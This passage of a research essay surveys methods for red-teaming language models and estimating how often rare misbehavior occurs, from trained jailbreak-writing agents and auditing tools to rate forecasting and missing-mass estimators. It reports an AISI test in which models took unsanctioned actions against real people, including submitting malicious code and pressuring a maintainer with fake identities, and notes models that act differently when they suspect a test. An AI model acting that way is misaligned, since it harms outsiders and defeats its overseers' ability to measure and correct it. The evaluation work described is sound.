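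Flow networks can also end up producing only a narrow range of prompts. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that these networks are notorious for unstable training and mode collapse, and that noisy rewards make the collapse worse. They compare prompts in pairs, which avoids the need to estimate Z. If two prompts have rewards of 4 and 3, their probabilities should also have a ratio of 4 to 3, whatever Z is. They also filter out unreliable rewards and add a safeguard against getting stuck on gibberish.

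### Training a new searcher to avoid the old one's strategies

Li and colleagues train what they call investigator agents, models that receive a target response and write a prompt to produce it. They get variety by training several investigators in turn:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target model's responses, then train an investigator to work backward from response to prompt.
2. Have it write several prompts for each target response, and train it to prefer those that make the response more likely.
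3. Start again from the investigator of step 1, but lower the reward for prompts that the earlier investigators were likely to write.
4. Repeat step 3 a few times, then draw prompts from all the trained investigators in equal shares.

This is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 optimization method that builds its solution as a mixture and adds one component per round. From the second round on, the reward for prompt x and response y is

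log p(y | x) − λ · log p_old(x | y)

where p is the target model's probability of giving the response and p_old is the earlier investigators' probability of writing the prompt. Suppose one prompt asks the model to repeat a phrase, and works with probability 0.9. Another leads up to the phrase with a topic heading, and works with probability 0.3. The earlier investigators would write the first with probability 10^−3 and the second with probability 10^−12. If λ is 0.5, the rewards are 3.3 and 12.6, so the new investigator learns to use headings even though they work less often. (The figures are invented.)

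Something similar happened when the targets were passages of ordinary text. The first investigator mostly repeated the passage, the second put a table of facts before it, and the third wrote natural lead-ins. Li and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is higher when an investigator's prompts are less predictable. Entropy fell from 0.90 to 0.40 in the first round of reward training, then rose to 2.58 in the second. The second investigator was worse at producing the passages, but later ones recovered most of the loss. When the researchers extended the procedure to nine rounds, they saw little improvement after about the fourth.

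Each of 50 harmful requests counted as a success if any of 25 prompts worked. The first investigator succeeded on 98% of requests and the next three on 80% to 88%. The mixture of all four also succeeded on 98%, while entropy rose from 0.30 to 2.08. Variety therefore did not lower success by this measure, though a best-of-25 score can hide a large drop in how often individual prompts work.

The evidence that different investigators expose different faults is weaker. In a test on 3,600 common misconceptions, the first investigator got the model to endorse 83.7% of them within 25 prompts. Pooling all 75 prompts from three investigators raised this to 93%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that different strategies suit different misconceptions, but 75 prompts would probably succeed on more misconceptions than 25 even if they all came from one investigator. With 25 prompts drawn from the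 mixture, the model endorsed 85.2%, only 1.5 points more than with the first investigator.

The penalty can also reward superficial change, because it depends on how likely the earlier investigators were to write a prompt in exactly those words. In a test with harmful sentences as targets, the printed examples from all four rounds tell the model to reply with the target sentence, and the later ones are increasingly garbled, even though entropy rose from 0.11 for the first investigator to 3.42 for the mixture. The penalty also rules out very little when an investigator is very narrow, because the next one only has to avoid the few prompts it usually writes. Li and colleagues therefore used an earlier, less narrow version of each investigator to define what the next one should avoid.

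The prompts that investigators learn from in step 1 also affect which attacks they find. Li and colleagues mainly used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, which may include jailbreaks written by people. As a check, they trained another first-round investigator on UltraChat, a synthetic collection. Both succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B, the model they had trained against. When the researchers tried the same attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those from the WildChat version worked for 26% of the requests and those from the UltraChat version for none. The two investigators had found very different sets of attacks, which could not be seen from their perfect scores on Llama.

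## From an exemplar to how often a behavior occurs

A search picks inputs that work, however rarely anyone sends them. Even if it filled every cell of a grid with working attacks, a developer could not learn from them how often her users will run into the behavior. This way of picking inputs makes the fourth premise, that the exemplar resembles the inputs the claim is about, almost certain to fail.

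### Turning attacks into a rate

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. The elicitation probability p(x) is the chance that the reply to input x shows the behavior. The elicitation rate averages this over a stated population:

rate = Σ over x of P(x) · p(x)

P(x) is x's share of the population. Suppose a chatbot sometimes insults people, and a trained attacker tries to provoke it. The figures are invented.

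| Kind of message | Share of users' messages | Chance of an insult | Share of attacker's prompts | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 90% | 0.1% | 10% | 9 |
| Fiction | 9% | 2% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Translation | 1% | 30% | 40% | 0.025 |

Users get an insult in 0.57% of replies and the attacker in 13%. The developer can estimate the users' rate from the attacker's results by weighting them to correct for the uneven sampling, as Oikarinen and colleagues did with photographs. The weight for each type of prompt is its share of users' prompts divided by its share of the attacker's. Out of 1,000 attacks, she can expect 0.1 insults from plain questions, 10 from fiction and 120 from translations. Multiplying these by their weights gives 0.9, 1.8 and 3.0, which add up to the users' rate of 5.7 per 1,000.

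That works on average, but a single batch can be far off. The attacker devotes 90% of its effort to kinds of message that make up 10% of the traffic, so it sends only 100 plain questions. These usually produce no insult, and the estimate is then about 0.48%. If they produce one, it counts as nine and the estimate rises to 1.38%.

If the attacker never writes translations, reweighting can't recover the true rate, because there are no translation results to weight. Suppose the attacker sends 10% plain questions and 90% fiction. The weighted estimate is now 0.27%, less than half the true rate. It is still usable as a lower bound, on average, since the missing messages can only add insults. Trained attackers tend to narrow the range of messages they send, so gaps like this should be common.

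Even with every kind covered, the calculation assumes that the attacker's translation requests provoke insults as often as ordinary people's do. Optimized requests probably provoke them more often. Weighting each exact prompt separately would avoid the assumption, but a string of gibberish tokens that no user will type would get a weight of practically zero, so the search would add almost nothing to the estimate.

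### A lower bound for the prompts in hand

Measuring p(x) for even one prompt takes many samples when the behavior is rare. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, a tester who collects 500 replies will see none 61% of the time (0.999^500). This rarity also makes it hard to train an attacker, because it gets no reward to learn from when all the sampled replies are harmless.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, ran into this problem in 2025 while training agents (successors to the investigator agents of Li and colleagues) to write realistic prompts that bring out a behavior described in words. Its solution was the propensity bound, which the lab's entry on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes as a lower bound on "how often and how much" a model's responses meet the stated criteria. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on the lab's work, Schwettmann explains that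 the replies come from a separate proposal model, which gives the agent a smoother reward.

The usual bound of this type looks like this:

log p(x) ≥ average over replies y from the proposal model of [log s(y) + log m(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Here m is the target model's probability of giving reply y, q is the proposal model's, and s(y) is a score between 0 and 1 for how fully the reply shows the behavior. With graded scores, p(x) becomes the target's average score. The last two terms correct for the proposal model writing bad replies far more often than the target would.

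Suppose the target has two harmful replies to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.02%, so p(x) is 0.12%. If the proposal model produces each of them half the time, the bound is 0.089%. If it produces them in the target's ratio of five to one, the bound is exactly 0.12%. If it produces only the first, the bound is 0.1%. A poor proposal model therefore makes the bound looser but still valid. The tester also doesn't have to wait for the target to produce a harmful reply on its own.

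But the bound covers only the prompts she supplies. In one of Schwettmann's examples, an agent found that Qwen recommended self-injury in reply to a message from a simulated depressed user. This doesn't show how many real users write such messages, and Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques don't measure how likely the situations they find are in the real world. She suggests measuring behavior directly on user data where a lab has it, or building realistic simulated users to compare models. A simulator at least makes P(x) explicit, though the resulting rate applies to simulated users.

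### Searching for categories instead of prompts

The other unknown in the formula is P(x), which is tiny for any single prompt. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, avoid this problem by searching for categories of query, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." The overall violation rate is at least a category's share of the traffic times the violation rate within that category. If one query in a million falls into a category and half of those draw a violation, a billion queries will produce about 500 violations in that category.

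The method starts from 1.4 million queries that people sent to chatbots or wrote for public datasets. A large model listed ten attributes of each query, and the researchers used these to train two smaller models, one that generates plausible categories and one that writes queries in a given category. For each principle the target model is supposed to follow, they also trained a model to score how badly a reply violates it and a filter to reject queries that openly ask for bad behavior.

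Rahn and colleagues search in two ways. The first uses reinforcement learning to push the category generator toward high-scoring categories, while the query writer stays frozen so that the queries inside each category remain varied and natural. The second keeps the five worst query-reply pairs found so far and asks a large model what the queries have in common. It then samples new queries from that description, from versions with some attributes dropped, and from random categories. This second search tends to settle quickly into a local optimum that depends heavily on its starting queries, so they run 15 copies from different starts.

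They tried this on seven models with 12 principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. Many of the resulting queries are innocent. GPT-4.1-Mini often recommended weapons and other contraband when asked for prison survival items. Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a long-range timeline of technology. Claude Sonnet 4 described its own childhood in China when asked for an essay about the Spring Festival.

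For comparison, they drew categories at random, which they liken to "simulating a deployment". Each method was allowed 102,400 queries to the target, with 16 per category. For the principle against AI supremacy, the best random category scored 2.9 on Llama, while the two searches reached 11.7 and 10.9. The searches beat random sampling in every setting, although the researchers tested all 12 principles only on Llama and compared four models on three of the principles.

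These scores are on an arbitrary scale, so they don't measure the share of replies that violate the principle. The comparison also left out the filter, and some high-scoring categories may consist of queries that invite violations. A developer can estimate the violation rate in the winning category by drawing fresh queries from it and counting violations. The queries need to be fresh because choosing the highest of several thousand averages, each over only 16 scores, favors categories that scored high by chance.

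She also needs to know what share of her traffic falls in the category. Each added attribute shrinks that share, so a very specific category can have nearly the same problem as a single optimized prompt. For example, one category that led Claude Opus 4.1 to suggest felonies covers requests for exactly ten grey-market car business ideas, in a list, with brief descriptions, in a minimalist style. A developer can still count the queries in her logs that fit this description, which she can't usefully do with one optimized prompt.

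### Extrapolating from the worst of a thousand

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sample queries at random instead of searching for them. They measure each query's elicitation probability and how quickly the highest values rise as the sample grows. Because the sample is random, the strongest of 1,000 queries gives an estimate of how common queries that strong are, roughly one in 1,000, which an optimized prompt can't provide.

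Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assumes that for large n the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

log(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample, then use the fit to estimate ψ for a much larger n and convert it back into a probability. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after one of the three distributions that the extremes of large random samples tend toward under fairly general conditions.

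If Q(n) is written as 10^−k, the formula means that k shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−4. Here k falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two thirds. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, far above any probability in the sample.

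The same curve gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold and the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment. For n queries with one reply each, that chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful reply across many queries can be high even if the chance for each query is tiny. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

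In the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Underestimates can lead a developer to think a model is safer than it is, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

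A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use because the researchers sampled full replies and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5, but the probabilities were larger in this test, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would produce the harmful information more than half the time. They also did well on 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), where the behavior was choosing a power-seeking or similar answer to a multiple-choice question.

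All of this depends on the test queries coming from the same population as the later ones. They did in the experiments because one generator wrote both. In real use, the later queries may differ because attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. A line fitted to the ten highest scores is also noisy, and the longest extrapolation the researchers tested was a factor of 1,000.

I would worry most about the straight line itself.

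Suppose one message in a million contains a password that makes the model misbehave every time, like the planted triggers in *ContextBench*. The other messages' elicitation probabilities are unaffected by the password, so a line fitted to them will miss it. A search might find the password if getting closer to it makes the misbehavior more likely.

Jones and colleagues accept that searching and forecasting fail in different ways. An optimizer can find failures too rare to come up in practice and can miss common ones. They suggest weighing the two methods against each other when deciding whether to release a model.

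### A safety ranking that changed with the method

Developers often want to know which of several models misbehaves less. The measured rates change with the method, but a ranking that stayed the same would still be useful. Bloom, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, can compare models in this way. Given a description of a behavior, it generates scenarios, plays the user in conversations with the target model, and grades each conversation from 0 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviors, including self-preservation and going along with users' delusions. Each rate is measured over scenarios that a language model wrote to give the behavior a chance to appear.

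BLOOM-WILT, a 2026 extension, lets the auditor make several attempts at each scenario and revise its strategy after seeing the grades. It also tilts the target's choice of words toward what the same model would write if told to misbehave, excluding words that are too improbable under the untilted model. In tests on four small models and eight behaviors, BLOOM-WILT drew out more of the behavior than the ordinary tool in 30 of 32 combinations and overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models.

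Qwen3.5-4B's average grade for encouraging self-harm was 23.5% of the maximum with one conversation per scenario, 51% with the best of several, and 100% with BLOOM-WILT.

A ranking of this kind measures how models respond to one amount and type of pressure. Suppose model A misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary conversations and model B in 1 of every 100, but a determined auditor can raise A's rate to 90% and B's only to 40%. A is safer for ordinary users and B is safer against determined attackers. Both rankings are right, so a developer has to decide which one she needs.

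Tilting the output complicates this further, because no user can do it. The words in BLOOM-WILT's conversations are individually plausible. The untilted model gives them an average probability of 56%, slightly more than in ordinary conversations. But small increases in probability multiply over a reply. If the tilt triples the probability of the chosen word at five points, the whole reply becomes 243 times as likely as in normal use. The conversations are good examples of what the model could say, and useful for training it not to. Estimating how often it would say such things requires correcting for the tilt, much as the weights correct for the attacker's prompts.

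### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Sometimes a behavior appears without anyone optimizing for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test from July 2026. The institute gave seven models a challenge on a simulated network, 122 times in all, with internet access and some of their safety filters off. The models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, a model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

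The 19 actions came from only ten of the 122 runs, so dividing 19 by 122 to get 16% doesn't give a useful rate. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined.

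Even the 21% figure is less reliable than it looks. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to treat the task as impossible within the rules. UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other settings.

In October 2026 the institute published replays of the worst case. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, with simulated tools in place of the real internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 went ahead with the attack in every sample. When they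 added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

They also asked the model directly about the situation. With about four edits, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued as often as before. Asking a model whether an action is wrong is therefore a poor way to estimate how often it will take that action.

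The researchers built 100 simulated scenarios of the same general type to see how far the behavior extends. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models were at 1% or below. Mythos 5's rate was 21% in the original runs, 60% across the scenarios, and 100% in replays that began when it was already about to attack. These rates measure different things, and none is the rate in ordinary use.

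The low figures are also hard to interpret. Newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the drop comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% has a similar problem, because the model stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated. Here the fourth premise also requires the scenario to look realistic to the model, which it may not do even if it looks realistic to the researchers.

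### Varying the conditions

A rate measured in one setting would be more useful if researchers knew what changes it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues varied 12 features of the environment and measured their effects on unsanctioned behavior in 23 language models across 11 test environments. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they should matter if a model is pursuing its own goals, and six were not. The two groups explained about equal amounts of the behavior. Strategic features had neither more nor less influence on more capable models, though there was some evidence that these models were more sensitive to conflicts between goals.

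The study estimated these effects with generalized linear models, which typically add up the effects of features on a transformed scale such as the logarithm of the odds. For example, a feature that triples the odds raises a 2% rate to 5.8% and a 50% rate to 75%. A developer who knew each feature's effect, and how often each combination of features occurs among her users, could predict a rate for a population she had never tested.

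The prediction would be wrong if features interact in ways the model leaves out. Rahn and colleagues found categories that suggest features do interact this way. A question about the future of technology was far more likely to produce talk of AI supremacy when it was in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list.

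## How many exemplars a claim needs

One exemplar can prove that a behavior exists, but no number of tests that fail to produce it can prove that it doesn't exist without some knowledge of the untested inputs. Claims between these two extremes require anywhere from a handful of exemplars to several million.

### One exemplar, checked

For an existence claim, the main task is to check that the exemplar is real. If an automatic judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a search that draws 1,000 harmless replies will produce about ten false successes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with people's labels in two audits, and both times the judge called models vulnerable too often. The paper corrects for this by multiplying the rate the judge reports by the judge's precision, which is the share of its positive verdicts that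 people confirm. With a precision of 60%, a reported rate of 20% becomes 12%. This corrects the rate but doesn't identify which flagged replies are real successes, so somebody has to read the one the tester wants to rely on.

She should also rerun the prompt many times. A prompt that works one time in 20 has a 77% chance of failing five times in a row (0.95^5). She needs 59 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior again.

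### Starting points and clean trials

Suppose a basin of attraction captures a share q of the possible starting points. Then n independent random starts all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the number of starts needed for a 95% chance of reaching the basin, which is roughly 3/q when q is small:

| Share of starts the basin captures | Starts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
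| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are for finding one particular basin. If ten basins capture 10% each, 29 starts will miss at least one of them about 40% of the time, and finding all ten with 95% confidence takes 51 starts.

Usually nobody knows q, but a worst-case claim can rely on a cruder guarantee that doesn't need it. If the starts are independent and get the same treatment, each is equally likely to produce the highest score, so the next start beats the best of n with probability at most 1/(n + 1). At least one of the next n starts beats it with probability at most one half. After 29 starts, one more is unlikely to find a higher score, but another 29 might well. The guarantee doesn't limit how much higher the new score could be.

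The same equation applies to random trials of a finished model. A model that fails at rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications and described it as accurate for more than 30 patients. For ten trials without a failure, the rule gives a limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

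A tester who sees no failures in 300 random conversations can put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures. To lower the limit to one in a million, she would need three million conversations without a failure. If one of n conversations fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that before using the rule of three, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for adverse effects. If a judge notices only half of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The trials also have to be random draws from the population in the claim. Three thousand failed attacks by one trained attacker limit that attacker's success rate to about 0.1%, but provide very little evidence about other attackers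 or about users.

When failures occur, estimating their rate p to within a margin m takes about 3.84 · p(1 − p)/m² random draws. For a neuron that fires on 2% of uploaded photographs, a margin of one percentage point requires about 750 photographs. Checking a description takes fewer draws because a rougher estimate is enough. Estimating the description's precision to within ten points takes about 100 random inputs that fit it.

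### Kinds that nobody has seen yet

None of these formulas measures how much variety a collection has missed, but a tester can estimate this from the kinds of exemplar that turned up only once. Suppose she has 200 exemplars of 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear once. If she sets one exemplar aside at random, its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if it is one of those 12, which has a 12 in 200 chance. So about 6% of new exemplars should belong to a kind she hasn't seen.

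This is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the probability that the next exemplar is of an unseen kind:

missing mass ≈ f₁/n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. It goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives a formula for its typical error that also uses f₂, the number of kinds seen twice. In the example the error is about 2.4 percentage points. With 200 draws it can't be much more than 5.5 points for any distribution of kinds.

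Anne Chao's estimator, from 1984, turns the same two counts into a number of unseen kinds:

unseen kinds ≥ (n − 1)/n · f₁²/(2f₂)

Here that is 0.995 × 144/12, or about 12, so there are probably at least 52 kinds in all. To see where the formula comes from, suppose the rare kinds are all equally common and each is expected to appear λ times in the sample. Then the numbers of these kinds seen zero times, once and twice are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. The 12 kinds seen once and 6 seen twice fit λ = 1, which implies 12 unseen kinds.

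If some rare kinds are much rarer than others, the true number of unseen kinds is higher, so the result is a lower bound, and it can be a very loose one. A missing mass of 6% might consist of 12 kinds that each make up 0.5% of exemplars, or of 6,000 kinds that each make up 0.001%. In the second case, a sample of 200 would contain about 12 of the 6,000 kinds, nearly all of them once, and the tester's counts could look much the same as in the first case.

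The tester may also want to know what more work would bring. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), which applies these methods to text that models generate, uses the Good–Toulmin estimate for this. If she increases the sample by a fraction t, the expected number of new kinds is

t · f₁ − t² · f₂ + t³ · f₃ − …

With another 100 exemplars, t is 0.5 and the first two terms sum to 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. The later terms barely change this. But if the sample more than doubles, t exceeds 1, so its powers grow and the estimate becomes erratic.

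A kind seen once or twice is hardly better understood than one never seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a minimum number of times.

### Counting program paths like beetles

Fuzzing is automatic software testing that feeds a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any crash it. A security researcher who has fuzzed a program for a week without a crash has to estimate what the search missed, as does a red-teamer whose search has failed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery*, noticed that ecologists had been working on this problem for decades, since they have to estimate how many species they missed when they sample insects in a rainforest. In Böhme's version, each test input corresponds to a sampled insect, and its species is the path it takes through the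 program, together with whether the program crashes.

In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, of which 447 had been taken by only one input and 70 by two. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path, and the chance that it would reveal a new crash is no higher. AFL's display shows only the time since the last new path, which is a poor guide because it can jump by several orders of magnitude within a minute. Chao's estimator indicates that AFL had found 78% of the paths it could reach after 12 hours and 98% after 24. Böhme suggests continuing at 78% and probably stopping at 98%.

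In the same example, the 12-hour figures imply a total of at least 6,370 paths, but after a full week AFL had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408. The lower bound was almost a thousand too high. By the usual formula, its random error was only about 220 paths, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, the bound was wrong because AFL doesn't sample from a fixed distribution. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that took interesting paths, so a path that is rare early in the run can become common later.

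An extrapolation can also be too low. Ten minutes into the test, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme extrapolated that it would reach 71.7% in another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Most of his other forecasts were within a percentage point of the actual figure, especially later in the test, when there was little left to find.

### From the next input to the next user

Böhme's figure concerns fuzzer-generated inputs. In July 2026, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas applied the same fraction to people who try out software before its release, in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. They argue that if each observation is a real user encountering a defect, the share of defects seen once is a cautious estimate of the chance that a user will encounter an unknown one. This approach gives common defects more weight than obscure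 ones and requires no model of how people use the program.

The estimate is an upper bound only on average, and its average overstatement is at most 1/n, or half a percentage point for 200 observations. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples.

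A developer who wants a bound that holds for her own sample has to add a margin. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that with 95% confidence the estimate is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 · √(ln 80/n)

For 200 exemplars the margin is 36 percentage points, which raises 6% to 42%. Reducing it to five points takes about 10,300 exemplars. The margin is far wider than the typical error of 2.4 points because the guarantee covers every possible distribution.

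She also has to decide whether to count failures or conversations as observations. Suppose 10,000 conversations contain 200 failures, with the same 12 singletons. The next failure has about a 6% chance (12/200) of being of a new kind, but the next conversation has only a 0.12% chance (12/10,000) of containing a new kind of failure. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that public bug reports are unsuitable for either calculation, because people usually report a defect once, however many users it affects.

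One defect can keep users from finding another. A user whose program crashes at the sign-in screen never reaches the faulty menu behind it. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that their estimate covers hidden defects automatically, since no more users can reach the menu than get past the screen. They are right about the current software. But a sign-in crash that 30% of users hit is not a singleton, so it adds nothing to the estimate, and once the developer fixes it, those users move on to code they have never tested. Blocking a common jailbreak has the same effect, so the repaired model needs a new sample.

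### Two searches that overlap

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how much both missed. Suppose one red team finds 30 kinds of failure, another finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all kinds, then the estimated total is 20 divided by 0.4, or 50. The two lists together contain 38 kinds, so an estimated 12 are missing. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap.

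This assumes that being on one list makes a failure neither more nor less likely to be on the other, which is doubtful for red teams. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, 30 easy to find and 70 hard, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each list then has about 34 kinds, about 25 of them shared, which gives an estimated total of 46. That is less than half the true number, and the error can't be detected from the two lists alone.

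*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, November 2026) measures how often estimates of AI agents' unlogged actions fail. In the main experiment, two logs lost records whenever the software that forwarded them stopped, and a third source showed the system's final state. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting these as misses lowers the share from 97% to 90%. When the estimate used only the two logs, which failed together, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs.

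In four earlier studies he simulated the losses, and the estimate often went wrong without any sign of trouble in its output. He derives six conditions for relying on it:

1. No trusted counter already numbers every action. (Otherwise one can just read the counter.)
2. Exact identifiers link the records of the same action in different logs. When he matched records by what the action did, the interval was right 89% of the time in one environment and 40% in another.
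3. At least two logs list every type of action item by item, and no log loses a whole batch at once. When agents could run many operations through a script that the logs recorded as one call, the figure was 76%.
4. One of the sources is of a different kind from the others.
5. That source sees the actions the others lost as well as it sees the rest. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state didn't show, the figure fell to 19%.
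6. The interval is wide enough to allow for losses that come in blocks. Without this, the figure was 56%.

Theodoro stresses that only a review of the system's design can establish these conditions. To meet the second condition, red teams need a firm rule for deciding when two failures are the same kind. To meet the fourth and fifth, they need a second team whose method misses different failures, because two teams that both run GCG, the token-swapping search, will agree far too often.

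### Searches that don't sample

All of the estimates of unseen variety assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. A trained attacker breaks this assumption. As its attacks narrow, fewer kinds appear only once, so the estimated missing mass falls even if there are new failures left to find. If a search keeps only one winner per category, every entry appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is 100% however thorough the search was.

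A tester can avoid both by freezing the attacker and then drawing a fresh sample from it. The estimate then describes what this attacker would still produce if it kept writing. Böhme similarly limits his results to inputs that AFL can generate from its starting files. A companion article, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), limits the guarantee to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's, and recommends that security certificates state such conditions.

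Exemplars that grow from the same seed, such as one starting prompt, also tell the tester less than their number suggests. If each seed produces m exemplars whose results have a correlation of ρ with each other, n exemplars carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. For 200 exemplars from 10 seeds, with a correlation of 0.5, this is 200/10.5, or about 19. If none of the 200 shows a failure, the limit on the failure rate is therefore around 15%, and not the 1.5% that the rule of three gives for 200 independent trials. Collecting more from the same seeds hardly helps, since even an unlimited number from 10 seeds is worth only 20. One exemplar from each of 20 seeds does as well.

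*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses a more general form of this correction for jailbreaks. It measures the similarity of two attacks by the proportion of building blocks they share, ignoring any that all the attacks use. This is practical, but two attacks with different building blocks may still succeed or fail together. Theodoro's experiment has the same problem, because its 277 runs replay sessions from a shared pool. His estimate of the dependence would make them equivalent to about 95 independent runs, though he considers it too imprecise to be conclusive.

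Seeds distort the estimate of unseen kinds even more. Suppose each of 10 seeds leads to 20 versions of a single kind of exemplar, and the 10 kinds are all different. No kind appears only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. But every seed has produced a new kind, and the eleventh probably will too. Counting seeds instead of exemplars fixes this, because all 10 seeds produced a kind that no other seed did, which gives an estimate of 100%.

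The answer also depends on what counts as a kind. The 1,200 gibberish suffixes for Gemma 2 are all worded differently, so the missing mass is 100% if kinds are defined by wording, but zero if they are defined by the mechanism the suffixes seem to share, which would make them all one kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups texts by shared words and notes that this inflates the estimate by counting paraphrases as different kinds. It therefore treats its results as upper limits on novelty. Grouping too coarsely makes the estimate too low, which is the more dangerous mistake for a safety claim.

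### Chosen prompts treated as all prompts

Psychologists made a related mistake for years. Suppose researchers want to know whether people recognize nouns faster than verbs, and test 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. They treat the people as a sample and check whether the difference would hold for others, but they treat the 40 words as the whole language. If these nouns happen to be easy, testing more people will only make the researchers surer of a difference they would not find with other words. In 1973 Herbert Clark called this the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". According to *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, which extends the argument to faces, pictures and other test materials, Coleman had raised the problem in 1964.

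Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which there was no real difference. In extreme cases, the usual tests found one at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% had an actual rate of at least 50%.

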